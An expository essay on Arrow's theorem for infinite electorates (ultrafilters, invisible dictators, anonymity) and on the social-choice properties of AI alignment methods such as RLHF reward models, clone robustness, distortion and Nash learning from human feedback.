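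### Sorting objects into categories

The same pattern appears in problems that don't involve preferences. One example is Maniquet and Mongin's classification problem, where every individual and collective sorting must put at least one object in each category. *Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* shows that a free ultrafilter gives a rule without a dictator on any infinite population, so Maniquet and Mongin's dictatorship theorem, like Arrow's, fails for infinite populations.

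The paper then covers collective classifications that may put an object in several categories at once. For example, a city's residents might sort project proposals under headings such as arts, biodiversity and climate, and an urban-greening project might reasonably appear under two. With an infinite population, the paper's "Fréchet rule" puts an object in every category that infinitely many voters chose for it. If infinitely many residents choose biodiversity for the project, infinitely many choose climate and only a million choose arts, it appears under biodiversity and climate but not arts. The rule never leaves a category empty. There are only finitely many ways to sort the objects, so infinitely many voters must have submitted the same classification, and that classification uses every category.

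The Fréchet rule has no dictator and treats all voters alike. It can be defined explicitly, without an ultrafilter or the axiom of choice. This suggests that the difficulty with Fishburn's rule comes more from requiring a single definite answer on every profile than from the infinite electorate.

Under a similar rule for preferences, the group prefers x to y when all but finitely many voters do, and is otherwise indifferent. This rule is explicit, treats voters alike and satisfies unanimity and independence. Its decisive coalitions are the cofinite ones, which form a filter but not an ultrafilter. As a result, strict preference is transitive but indifference is not, which Hansson's weaker requirement allows. The group is also indifferent whenever infinitely many voters stand on each side, which covers most of the disagreements one would want a rule to settle.

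### Requiring that every voter can matter

The problem also arises in the philosophy of language. Vague or ambiguous words allow competing perspectives on which sentences are true. In a nineteenth-century New York court case, an inspector of fish oil demanded a fee for three casks of whale oil, and the dispute was about whether whales counted as fish. List, Egré and Dietrich (2026), in *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, treat such perspectives as voters and ask how their verdicts could determine what is true overall.

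List and colleagues require the overall verdict to exist for every combination of perspectives, to match the perspectives when they agree about everything, and to depend, for each sentence, only on the perspectives' verdicts on that sentence. If the overall verdict must also be classical, meaning that it is consistent and makes exactly one of each sentence and its negation true, then with finitely many perspectives one of them must be a dictator. They connect this result to the epistemic theory of vagueness, which holds that there is a correct line between bald and not bald even though we may not know where it is. With infinitely many perspectives, free ultrafilters provide rules without a dictator, so the dictatorship theorem fails just as Arrow's does.

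This escape fails if we also require sensitivity, which means that each perspective must make a difference at least once: there must be two profiles that differ only in that perspective's verdicts but lead to different overall verdicts. No free ultrafilter satisfies this condition. Suppose a sentence comes out true with the support of some perspective i. The set of perspectives that support it is in the ultrafilter, and so is the set of all perspectives except i. Their intersection is therefore also in the ultrafilter, so the sentence would have come out true without i's support. A dictatorship also fails the condition, because only the dictator's verdicts ever matter. List and colleagues show that once sensitivity is added, no method satisfies all the conditions, whether there are finitely or infinitely many perspectives.

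If overall truth can have gaps but must include everything that follows from the sentences it makes true, the only method left is supervaluationism. It counts a sentence as true only if the sentence is true on every perspective. Even the rule that accepts whatever is true on all but finitely many perspectives fails, because no single perspective can affect its result.

The same argument applies to Arrow's problem if voters may not submit ties: no Arrow-consistent rule, on any electorate of two or more, lets every voter matter. If voters may submit ties, a rule can meet this condition. It can use a free ultrafilter first, then have voter 0 break any ties that leaves, voter 1 break any that still remain, and so on. Each voter then makes a difference on a profile where everyone else is indifferent. This is enough to satisfy sensitivity, though it gives each voter hardly any influence.

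A defender of the infinite-electorate view can also question whether sensitivity is a fair test. Voting by population share fails it too in an infinite electorate, because one person's change of mind never alters a percentage. Economists often use infinite populations to make each individual negligible, so a condition that forbids negligible individuals rules out those models along with the ultrafilter. Still, Fishburn's rule gives up individual influence to avoid a dictator. Unless it breaks ties by other means, no single voter can change the result.

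### What a defender still has to show

Fishburn proved that Arrow's conditions are consistent for infinite electorates. Anyone recommending a rule on that basis would also have to show that it treats people acceptably. No finite group can decide the outcome under such a rule, but Pazner and Wesley observed that an infinite coalition can be arbitrarily small and still decide everything. No rule of this kind can treat all voters alike, either. Mihara judges such rules "not very appealing" for democratic decisions.

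Mihara suggests, as a partial defence, that a rule can be unattractive alone but useful as part of a larger procedure. For example, choosing a dictator by lottery is much easier to defend than having a permanent dictator, and other theorists have studied procedures in which a "kingmaker" chooses who will decide. Similarly, one group might choose an ultrafilter rule for another group to use. But Mihara leaves the properties of such a procedure for later work, and its fairness would depend largely on how the first group made its choice.

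A defender also has to show that someone could use the rule. The proof of Fishburn's theorem does little to show this, because it doesn't identify a particular ultrafilter. Another proof wouldn't solve the problem, because any such rule yields a free ultrafilter, and proving that a free ultrafilter exists requires some form of the axiom of choice. Mihara's rule is explicit, but it covers only profiles built from a countable list of describable coalitions.

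## The view that power stays concentrated and people are treated unequally

Kirman and Sondermann accepted that, with infinitely many voters, a rule can satisfy Arrow's other conditions without a dictator, but they didn't think this solved Arrow's problem. In Noguchi's summary, they argued that a form of dictatorship remains because an infinitesimal group can impose its preferences even where no individual can. Later writers added that these rules cannot treat all voters alike, which would be a defect even if every decisive coalition were large.

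### How small a decisive coalition can be

In Kirman and Sondermann's continuum of voters, coalitions have weight but no single person does. If the whole electorate has weight 1, we can divide it into n groups of weight 1/n, for any whole number n. By the partition lemma, exactly one of these groups is decisive, so decisive coalitions can be as small as we like.

If we divide the continuum into n = 1,000,000 equal groups, the decisive group has a weight of 0.000001. If the continuum stands for a world of eight billion people, this is as though 8,000 people could overrule everyone else. With eight billion groups, the decisive one has the weight of a single person.

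We can make the cuts in any way. Suppose we line everyone up by income, cut the line in half, cut the decisive half in half again, and continue. The pieces close in on one point, say the 37th percentile, and the people within any distance of that point, however short, form a decisive coalition. Age and latitude have such points too. The intersection of decisive coalitions is decisive, so the people near the 37th percentile of income, 52 years of age and 48 degrees north also form a decisive coalition, however narrowly we define "near". We can add as many characteristics as we like, and the description will come to resemble that of one particular person, but it will never single anyone out.

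The textbook chapter *Consistent voting systems with a continuum of voters* gives a simple example of this. The voters are the points on a line from 0 to 1, and for every t above 0, the voters between 0 and t form a decisive coalition. Voter 0 is then the invisible dictator, since every decisive coalition includes people arbitrarily close to 0. But voter 0 has no power alone, and the outcome would be the same without their ballot. *Smallness of Invisible Dictators* (Torres, 2002) shows that in most cases of interest, we can make sense of invisible dictators as limits of ever-smaller decisive coalitions without using weights.

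The textbook chapter also shows that requiring honest voting leads to the same concentration of power. In a continuum of voters where coalitions of zero weight never affect the result, every rule that no coalition can manipulate has the same form as Pazner and Wesley's, in which an ultrafilter picks out one group of like-minded voters and their favourite wins. Power is still concentrated if we require only that small coalitions, say those with less than a thousandth of the total weight, can never gain by lying. We can divide the electorate into groups smaller than that and treat each group as one voter. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem then implies that one of the groups is a dictator.

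### Voters who exist only as limits

Kirman and Sondermann gave the phrase "invisible dictator" a precise meaning by enlarging the electorate. Each actual voter corresponds to a principal ultrafilter, and they added an ideal voter for every free ultrafilter. Mathematicians similarly enlarge the set of fractions by adding numbers such as the square root of 2. No fraction has a square of exactly 2, but the fractions 1.4, 1.41, 1.414 and so on get closer and closer to the number that does.

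An ideal voter has a ranking in every profile. If there are finitely many alternatives, exactly one group of real voters with the same ranking belongs to the ultrafilter. Takayama and Yokotani (2014), in *Serial Dictatorship with Infinitely Many Agents*, treat that group's ranking as the ultrafilter's ranking. The social ranking respects every strict preference in the ultrafilter's ranking, so the ideal voter meets the definition of a dictator. In the enlarged electorate, every Arrow-consistent rule has a dictator, who may or may not be a real person.

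An ideal voter is a limit of real ones because, for any finite list of coalitions, some real voter belongs to every decisive coalition on the list and to none of the others. The decisive coalitions on the list and the complements of the others all belong to the ultrafilter, so they have at least one voter in common. If this voter were an ordinary dictator, exactly the same coalitions on the list would be decisive. A longer list may require a different voter.

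Calling Kirman and Sondermann's ideal voter a dictator is more than a way of speaking, because that voter always shares a ranking with infinitely many real voters. We could also invent a fictional voter who always agrees with the Borda count and call that voter a dictator, but the Borda count can return a ranking that nobody holds, as when B comes first although everyone ranks it second. Kirman and Sondermann's rule still isn't dictatorial by Arrow's definition, but like a dictator's rule, it only returns rankings that some real voter holds.

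Chichilnisky and Heal describe something similar in their own rule, which takes a limit of individual preferences. With finitely many voters, the rule selects the last voter's preference, which makes that voter a dictator. An infinite population has no last voter, so the rule has no dictator.

### What a finite record looks like

Suppose an Arrow-consistent rule has made finitely many decisions, each ranking finitely many alternatives. By the partition lemma, each decision respects the strict preferences of some decisive set of like-minded voters. Any finite number of decisive sets share at least one real voter, so the rule has never overruled that voter on a strict preference in these decisions.

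Eastaugh describes a related result that Lewis proved in the 1980s for rules that a computer can carry out. Under such a rule, each profile has some voter whose strict preferences all prevail, though the voter may differ between profiles. The intersection property implies that, for any finite series of profiles, there is one voter whose strict preferences prevail in every profile in the series.

The voters who were on the winning side in every decision may be a tiny part of the electorate. Suppose there are ten decisions, each on three alternatives with no ties. If the six possible rankings are equally common each time, and a voter's ranking in one decision is independent of their rankings in the others, these voters make up 1/6¹⁰ of the electorate, or about one in 60 million. With a free ultrafilter, there are still infinitely many of them.

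In a large and varied population, a few people will agree with every decision by luck, whatever the rule, so a clean record is not suspicious in itself. Under an Arrow-consistent rule, though, someone always has a clean record, even if the series of profiles is contrived to prevent it. Majority voting does not guarantee this. Suppose the voters fall into Condorcet's three classes, with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, and a majority vote decides each pair. The first class loses on C against A, the second on A against B, and the third on B against C, so after three decisions everybody has lost at least once.

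Under a free ultrafilter, after any finite series of decisions, there is at least one voter whom the rule has never overruled. That voter is not a dictator, because a different series of decisions would have overruled them and favoured someone else, and the next decision could still go against any one of the voters who have won so far.

What follows about AI is inferred from the theorem and is not a published result. An AI system makes only finitely many decisions, even if it serves many people for a long time. If an Arrow-consistent rule settled all of them and nobody submitted ties, the system's complete log would be identical to that of a system built to obey one person. This holds even if the system could in principle produce infinitely many outputs, as long as each decision compares finitely many. Whether the rule has a dictator would depend entirely on what it would have done in situations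 that never arose.

That difference may still matter. A dictator who knows about their position can threaten people or sell favours. A voter who merely turns out to have won every time can't, because their ballot changed nothing and nobody knew in advance that they would keep winning. A free ultrafilter is therefore an improvement on a dictator if the worry is that one person will take control of an AI system, but hardly any improvement if the worry is that the system will serve too few people.

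### Why an audit cannot name anyone

Takayama and Yokotani define a non-principal, or free, ultrafilter as one in which no voter belongs to every member. For any voter, the coalition of everyone else is decisive because it leaves out only one person, so each voter is missing from at least one decisive coalition.

An auditor could try to find out who controls such a rule by testing whether particular coalitions are decisive. Each decisive coalition narrows the search because it overlaps with all the earlier ones, but after any finite number of tests, infinitely many suspects remain. The auditor can clear any one of them with one more test, by checking that everyone else can decide without them. Each person can be cleared this way even when the auditor knows that less than a millionth of the electorate controls the result. The usual remedy for concentrated power, finding the people who hold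 it and removing them, doesn't work here because removing any finite number of voters leaves the rule unchanged.

Giving the other voters a say when the decisive ones are indifferent doesn't spread power much either. Takayama and Yokotani study rules that choose one or more winners from any menu of options. They require an option to win alone if, compared with each other option, everyone likes it at least as much and someone likes it more. The choice must depend only on how voters rank the options on the menu, and withdrawing losing options must not change the winners. They prove that every such rule works through a chain of ultrafilters, each of which determines which groups of voters are decisive. The first narrows the menu to the options that a decisive group likes best. A second, on the voters who aren't indifferent among the remaining options, narrows the menu again, and so on until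 every voter is indifferent among those left. When the ultrafilters are free, Takayama and Yokotani call them "invisible serial dictators".

### Exchanging ballots between neighbours

Anonymity requires that the group ranking stay the same when voters exchange rankings. Suppose the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each even-numbered voter exchanges rankings with the next odd-numbered one, so 0 exchanges with 1 and 2 with 3.

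| | Even-numbered voters | Odd-numbered voters |
|---|---|---|
| Before the exchange | Prefer x to y | Prefer y to x |
| After the exchange | Prefer y to x | Prefer x to y |

Exactly one of the two coalitions is decisive. If it is the even-numbered voters, the group prefers x before the exchange and y after it, and if it is the odd-numbered voters, the order is reversed. Either way the group's preference changes, even though the exchange changed only who cast each ballot, so the rule violates anonymity.

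Mihara proves this for infinite electorates of every size, using the fact that any infinite set splits into two parts whose members pair off one to one. The result also holds for finite electorates of two or more voters, where a dictator can swap ballots with someone who disagrees.

Full anonymity is a very strong requirement in an infinite electorate, and a defender of the ultrafilter rules could reasonably reject it. If every hundredth voter prefers y to x and the rest prefer x, both groups are infinite, so we can pair their members off and swap their ballots. The 99 per cent majority for x becomes a 99 per cent majority for y, yet an anonymous rule must give the same result both times. Voting by population share also fails this requirement. The exchange between neighbours is harder to dismiss, because no ballot moves more than one place along the line and the population shares don't change.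 A rule that compared shares would declare a tie before and after the exchange, but an ultrafilter rule reverses its verdict.

Mihara's general theorem is that, for an infinite electorate and any coalition algebra, anonymity is inconsistent with unanimity and independence if and only if the algebra contains a coalition of the same size as its complement. Two coalitions are the same size if we can pair off their members. Otherwise, every coalition in the algebra is larger or smaller than its complement. The larger ones form an ultrafilter, and a rule that adopts the larger coalition's preference is anonymous. For example, the electorate might be as numerous as the points on a line, and the algebra might contain only the coalitions whose members we can list as a first, a second, a third and so on, together with their complements. The rule then always adopts the preference of the coalition that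 we can't list. Mihara considers this escape trivial because it works only if the rule never has to decide between two groups of equal size.

Mihara argues that anonymity should apply even to some exchanges of ballots that the planner cannot recognise. Mihara discusses an algebra that we can picture as a series of towns with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on residents, in which the planner sees only whole towns and combinations of them. Suppose every other town, starting with the first, prefers x, and the rest prefer y. No exchange can map whole towns onto one another, because no two have the same population. But residents can exchange ballots individually so that the two sets of towns swap preferences. Mihara argues that anonymity should apply to this exchange because the planner can recognise the profiles before and after it.

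Swapping ballots among finitely many voters does not change the result, for the same reason that losing a million ballots does not. Mihara states this for every Arrow-consistent rule without a dictator, but it can fail when there are ties. If voter 0 breaks the ties that a free ultrafilter leaves, and everyone except voters 0 and 1 is indifferent, then a swap between those two can change the result. When the ultrafilter decides the result, any two people are interchangeable. Individuals are then equal because none of them has any influence, and the inequality is between infinite groups.

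### An arbitrary choice, and conditions that bring the dictator back

Herzberg and Eckert (2010), in *Impossibility results for infinite-electorate abstract aggregation rules*, describe the main problem with free ultrafilters as their limited anonymity combined with the arbitrariness of choosing one. They credit Luc Lauwers and Luc Van Liedekerke, who wrote about both in 1995. The exchange between neighbours shows how the two problems are connected. Applying it to every coalition in a free ultrafilter produces another free ultrafilter, which gives the opposite verdict whenever the even-numbered voters oppose the odd-numbered ones. It is hard to think of a reason to prefer one ultrafilter over the other. Yet someone would have to choose, presumably the developer in the case of an AI system.

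Lauwers and Van Liedekerke also found that some natural further conditions bring the dictator back. Arrow requires the group ranking to be complete and transitive because the individual rankings are. We might also want it to keep other good properties that individual rankings may have, such as having a best alternative or being continuous. Continuity here means that a tiny change in an alternative never causes a sudden jump in its place in the ranking, whereas the continuity of Chichilnisky and Heal's rules concerns small changes in the voters' preferences.

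With a free ultrafilter, the group's ranking can lack both continuity and a best alternative, even when every voter's ranking has both. Suppose the alternatives are the tax rates from 0 to 100 per cent, and voter n's ideal rate is 1/n, so voter 1's is 100 per cent, voter 2's is 50 per cent, and so on. Each voter likes a rate less the further it is above or below their ideal, except that they rank zero below every other rate. These rankings can all be continuous. Now compare 2 per cent with 1 per cent. Everyone from voter 100 onwards has an ideal of 1 per cent or less and so prefers 1 per cent. Only finitely many voters can disagree, so the group prefers it too. The same reasoning applies to any two positive rates, so the group always prefers the lower one. But it ranks zero last, because every voter does. The group's ranking therefore has no best alternative and jumps at zero.

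Every free ultrafilter on these voters gives this result, so if we require the group ranking to keep either property, only principal ultrafilters remain and there is a dictator. Herzberg and Eckert extend the argument from preferences to groups that combine yes-or-no judgments or judgments about what is possible. They rely on profiles like this one, in which every voter has a favourite but each alternative is the favourite of only finitely many voters.

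This objection applies only when there are infinitely many alternatives. Any complete and transitive ranking of a finite set has at least one top alternative, and continuity does not restrict such a ranking. An AI system that ranks a handful of candidate answers would not have this problem, although one that had to set a quantity on a continuous scale might. The arbitrary choice of an ultrafilter and the failure of anonymity remain problems in both cases.

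### When the voters are not people

Mihara (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, concedes that arbitrarily small coalitions can dictate, and agrees with Lauwers and Van Liedekerke that ultrafilters don't capture what we ordinarily mean by "almost all". But Mihara denies that a good collective choice must always reflect the preferences of almost all "individuals", especially if these are not ordinary human beings. If each voter is a person-state pair, meaning one person's preferences in one possible state of the world, a rule that disregards most voters may be disregarding only unlikely states.

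This is a reasonable defence of small decisive coalitions in general, but it doesn't fit free ultrafilters well. Suppose there are finitely many people and the possible states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with probabilities that add up to 1. Then some finite set of states has a combined probability of more than 99.9 per cent. Those states account for only finitely many voters, so a free ultrafilter lets the remaining voters overrule them. The rule can therefore disregard preferences about those states and follow preferences about the others, which have a combined probability of less than 0.1 per cent.

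The defence also doesn't remove the inequality between people. If we group the person-state pairs by person, we get finitely many groups, exactly one of which is decisive. Whenever the person in that group prefers x to y in every state, society also prefers x to y, even if everyone else prefers y to x in every state.

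## The view that AI value learning lies outside the theorem

A third view is that the infinite version of Arrow's theorem has no bearing on AI, because present methods break Arrow's conditions. On this view, the methods' decisive coalitions need not form an ultrafilter, so there is no invisible dictator to worry about. Defenders of the infinite electorate and followers of Kirman and Sondermann disagree about the worth of an Arrow-consistent rule without a dictator, but both discuss it as a rule someone might use. AI developers use other methods. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, write that reinforcement learning from human feedback "largely sidesteps" the question of how to reconcile people's conflicting preferences.

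### How comparisons become scores

For a given prompt, let P(y ≻ z) be the share of the population that prefers response y to response z. Halpern and colleagues note that most of the methods in their survey take only these pairwise shares as input. To fit a reward model r, developers make the Bradley-Terry loss as small as possible:

L(r) = −average of P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t)

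The average is taken over pairs of responses from the pool that annotators compare. The Bradley-Terry model predicts P(y ≻ z) as σ(r(y) − r(z)), and the loss is lowest when these predictions are as close as possible to the real shares.

Suppose the developers know every share exactly and the reward model is unrestricted, so it can give each response any score regardless of the others. Halpern and colleagues prove that the best-fitting scores then rank the responses by their Borda scores. The Borda score of y is the average of P(y ≻ z) over the responses z in the pool. If all responses are equally common in the pool, this ranking is the same as the Borda count's.

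The proof is short. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score has no effect on the loss, so the derivative of the loss with respect to r(y) is zero. This works out to

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y ≻ z)

The right-hand side is the Borda score of y. The left-hand side is an increasing function of r(y), and the function is the same for every response. So ranking responses by r gives the same order as ranking them by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results.

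### A reversal in which nobody changes their mind

The equation guarantees only that each response's predicted record is right on average. Suppose 60 per cent of people rank three responses a, b, c and the other 40 per cent rank them b, c, a. Response a wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with b and 60 per cent with c, which averages 0.6. Response b wins 40 per cent against a and all of them against c, which averages 0.7. The reward model therefore puts b above a, although most people prefer a. Solving the equation for this population gives the following predictions:

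| Comparison | Actual share | Share that the fitted scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 60% | 42% |
| a over c | 60% | 78% |
| b over c | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the errors cancel when we average over each response's two comparisons.

Now suppose the 40 per cent switch from b, c, a to b, a, c. Everyone then prefers a to c, so a's average rises to 0.8 while b's stays at 0.7, and a moves above b. This violates independence, because the 40 per cent still prefer b to a and the other 60 per cent still prefer a to b.

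The second case needs a small fix because c now loses every comparison, so its best-fitting score falls without limit. Developers can prevent this by adding a penalty on large scores to the loss. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) that the scores still follow the average win rates with such a penalty.

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, produced a similar reversal in a trained language model. They simulated a population in which 40% of people rank the colours red, green, blue and 60% rank them blue, red, green. They used 2,048 simulated comparisons to train Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, to name a favourite colour. When the data covered only red and blue, the model almost always answered blue, the majority's choice. When the data also included green, it almost always answered red.

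Arrow's independence condition concerns changes in the voters' rankings, whereas this experiment added an option. But the same reversal can happen with all three colours present throughout. If everyone first ranks green last, it happens when the two people who favour red move green above blue.

Some developers take a majority vote on each pair of responses and then fit the scores to the results. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. The Copeland rule also violates independence. With Condorcet's three voters, each alternative wins one contest, so all three tie. If voter 3 switches from CAB to ACB, A wins two contests and B only one, so A moves above B even though every voter ranks A and B as before.

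### Rules that use only population shares

No rule that uses only population shares can be Arrow-consistent, however large the population, so these violations are not limited to the Borda count and the Copeland rule. This follows from the partition lemma rather than from any published work on AI.

The population can be divided into three groups of equal share. If the rule were Arrow-consistent, exactly one group, say the first, would be decisive. In one profile, the first group prefers x to y, the other two prefer y to x, and everyone ranks the remaining alternatives in the same order below both. The collective ranking must then put x above y. In a second profile, the first and second groups exchange rankings. The first group now prefers y to x, so the collective ranking must put y above x. But each ranking is held by the same share of the population in both profiles, so a rule that uses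 only shares must return the same collective ranking both times, which is a contradiction.

The argument works for a continuum of voters and for any finite population that can be divided into three equal groups. In other finite populations of two or more, swapping the ballots of the dictator and someone who disagrees gives the same contradiction. Collecting complete rankings instead of pairwise comparisons wouldn't help, because the share of people who hold each complete ranking is also the same in both profiles.

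The decisive coalitions of the Borda count do not form an ultrafilter. With m alternatives, a coalition can guarantee that x ranks above y only if it contains more than (m − 1)/m of the population. In the worst case, its members rank x just above y, which gives x a lead of one point per member, while everyone else ranks y first and x last, which gives y a lead of m − 1 points per person. A coalition therefore needs more than two thirds of the population with three alternatives, and more than 99 per cent with a hundred. This supports the claim that no tiny group controls a reward model through its rankings alone, but it also means that a very large majority may not get the ranking it wants.

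### Near-duplicate answers

In the 60–40 example, everyone at first ranks c immediately below b, as they might if it were a slightly worse paraphrase of b. a beats b by 60 per cent to 40 when c is not in the pool, but b scores higher than a once c is added. Someone can therefore change the result by adding a paraphrase, without changing anyone's opinion of a and b.

A duplicate can also help a third response. Suppose Condorcet's three rankings, ABC, BCA and CAB, are equally common. A, B and C then each have an average win rate of 1/2 against the others. Now suppose we add an exact copy of C, and people don't care which copy they get, so they choose between the two at random. B usually beats C, so the copy raises B's average to 5/9 and puts it first. A usually loses to C, so its average falls to 4/9.

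Halpern and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common because language models write the candidate responses and tend to produce the same few answers in different words. Procaccia and colleagues propose a requirement that adding a near-copy of a response should barely change the learned scores, and they prove that the standard method fails it. In their example, a language model wrote descriptions of Paris and played three types of annotator, who weighted food, art and romance differently. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave descriptions of romance the highest average score. After the researchers added near-copies to the data, descriptions of art scored highest. They caution that this single case doesn't show how often duplicates cause trouble in practice.

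Their remedy is to weight each response by the fraction of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the pool. Near-copies then share the weight a single response would have had. If A, B and C start with equal weights, the two copies of C count for a sixth each, and every average returns to 1/2. Halpern and colleagues point out that someone still has to decide how to measure the distance between responses. The remedy also doesn't restore independence, because once the weights are fixed, the scores depend only on population shares.

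### Unanimous preferences that training reverses

An unrestricted reward model respects unanimity, because a response that everyone prefers to another has a better average record. But it would be useless for responses outside the comparison data. A real reward model has to calculate scores from features of the text, which ties the score of one response to the scores of others.

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study the simplest case, in which a response's score is a weighted sum of its fixed numerical features and each voter's ranking also comes from such a sum. They prove that fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss, or any of a broad class of similar losses, can reverse a unanimous preference. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report an incorrect value in the proof but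 say it can be corrected.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure with a single voter. Suppose there are two features, and the voter gives the first a weight of 0.1 and the second a weight of 1:

| Response | First feature | Second feature | Voter's score | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | about 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
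| c | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.009 | about −0.01 |

The only voter prefers c to b. If the squares of the fitted weights must add up to 1, the loss is lowest when almost all the weight is on the first feature. That puts a far ahead of both b and c, whereas b and c differ so little that correcting their order would hardly reduce the loss. The fitted scores therefore rank b above c, contrary to the voter's preference.

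Without a limit on the weights, larger weights could get all three comparisons right. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that disagreement among several voters acts much like a limit. If some voters prefer y to z and others z to y, any large gap between the two scores is badly wrong for one side, so the loss penalises large weights.

More flexible reward models don't remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can fail for polynomial reward models of any fixed degree, and for simple neural networks of any fixed width of at least two, with suitable limits on their parameters. They point out that unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the number of human raters grows, but they treat principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness as the voters. When there are only a few principles, it is realistic for one response to be better on all of them, and that response can still receive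 a lower score.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that weighted sums respect unanimous preferences under idealised conditions, in which the compared responses differ equally often in every direction and always by the same distance. Even then, the scores can contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. Ge and colleagues instead use a rule that builds the ranking one place at a time from majority contests and never contradicts a unanimous preference. Nasipuri and colleagues add an individual correction to each response's score. These corrections can always enforce unanimity, but new responses don't have them. The team therefore also trains the weighted sum to make fewer errors without corrections, which reduced violations of unanimous and majority preferences by about 16 per cent on one set of real annotations.

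A method that violates unanimity is outside the scope of Arrow's theorem, as is one that violates independence, but nobody would recommend violating unanimity for that reason.

### Losses of average welfare

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how satisfied people are with the result on average. They assume that each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for each response and prefers y to z with probability σ(β(u(y) − u(z))), where β measures how reliably people choose the response they like better. If β is 5, a person picks the better response 99.3 per cent of the time when the two utilities differ by 1, and 62 per cent of the time when they differ by 0.1. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves, for the population where this ratio is largest.

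For example, let β be 5. Suppose 10 per cent of people give y a utility of 1 and x a utility of 0, while 90 per cent give x a utility of 0.045 and y a utility of 0. The large group's preference is so weak that its members choose x only 56 per cent of the time. But x still wins 50.1 per cent of all comparisons, so a reward model trained on them ranks x first. The average utility of x is about 0.04 and that of y is 0.1, so choosing x yields about 40 per cent of the utility that choosing y would.

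Gölz and colleagues prove that some loss of this kind is unavoidable. If each person provides one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least (β/2)(1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β), which is about 2.5 when β is 5. The Borda count does worse, with a distortion of at least about β when β is large, and at most some multiple of β².

With the usual limit on how far the model may differ from the original, the distortion of the standard method can grow exponentially with β. It can even be unbounded if the two responses in a comparison are not drawn independently.

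These are worst cases, and they depend on utilities, which Arrow's framework doesn't include. They are a drawback of learning from comparisons, separate from any violation of Arrow's conditions.

### Replacing the ranking with a lottery

A reward model ranks responses, but a language model doesn't need a ranking. It can give different answers on different occasions, so developers can aim for a lottery, which assigns a probability to each response. The margin of y over z is P(y ≻ z) − P(z ≻ y). A lottery is maximal if a response drawn from it has an average margin of at least zero over a response drawn from any other lottery. Maximal lotteries go back to work by Germain Kreweras in the 1960s. Fishburn, whose possibility theorem started the work on infinitely many voters, developed them in 1984.

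If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always picks it. If the majorities form a cycle instead, the lottery spreads the probability across several responses. For Condorcet's three voters, each alternative gets one third. In the 23-voter example from Conitzer and colleagues, A beats B by 1 vote, B beats C by 3 and C beats A by 7. The maximal lottery gives A a probability of 3/11, B 7/11 and C, the Borda winner, only 1/11.

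Nash learning from human feedback trains a language model towards such a lottery without fitting a reward model. It treats training as a game between two policies, or ways of choosing responses, and looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. In practice, a model improves by competing against responses it generated itself. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the ideal solution is a maximal lottery. In their colour experiment, a method of this kind answered blue almost every time, whether or not the data included green. When the simulated preferences formed a cycle, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the standard method settled on green. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with or without a limit on drift, Nash learning has a distortion of about β/2 for large β, which is the lowest any method can guarantee.

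Maura-Rivero and colleagues go further and describe maximal lotteries as the only probabilistic method that meets Arrow's main requirements "in a stochastic setting". They rely on *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017), which requires a collective preference between lotteries as well as between single alternatives. That preference must satisfy unanimity, and within any feasible set it may depend only on individual preferences over that set. But it doesn't have to be a transitive ranking. Condorcet's three voters still produce a majority cycle among the three lotteries that always give A, always give B and always give C, even though there is a best lottery overall.

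The probabilities also fail a natural version of Arrow's independence. In the 23-voter example, the lottery picks B more than twice as often as A. If every voter moved C to the bottom, A would beat both of the others by majority, and the lottery would always pick A, although no voter had changed their ranking of A against B. Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested independence only on a population in which blue beat both other colours by majority, so this failure couldn't arise. Halpern and colleagues also report that near-copies can change maximal lotteries, however close they are to the original, though exact copies do not.

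When one response has a majority over every other, a maximal lottery always chooses it, so even a large minority that prefers another response never gets it. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, give an example in which 50.1 per cent of people prefer the first of two responses. Without a limit on drift, both the standard method and Nash learning then always choose the first. If a few people change their minds and give the second a majority, both methods always choose the second.

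A random dictatorship avoids this by picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite response, so the chance of each response equals the share of people who rank it first. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that nobody gains by lying under this rule if people's utilities are weighted sums of fixed features. They also show that a single trained model can give each person the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship would.

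Kim and colleagues point out that pairwise shares don't contain enough information to run a random dictatorship. If half the population ranks three responses ABC and the other half CBA, every pair is tied at 50 per cent, and a random dictatorship would pick A half the time and C half the time. If the halves instead rank them BAC and CAB, every pair is still tied, but the random dictatorship would pick B and C half the time each. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which first-choice shares are compatible with the comparisons and build a lottery that guarantees each response some fraction of its share. Their method also satisfies a form of unanimity and limits how much a group can gain by misreporting. However, a response that beats every other by majority no longer appears every time, although developers can adjust this trade-off.

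### What giving up independence costs

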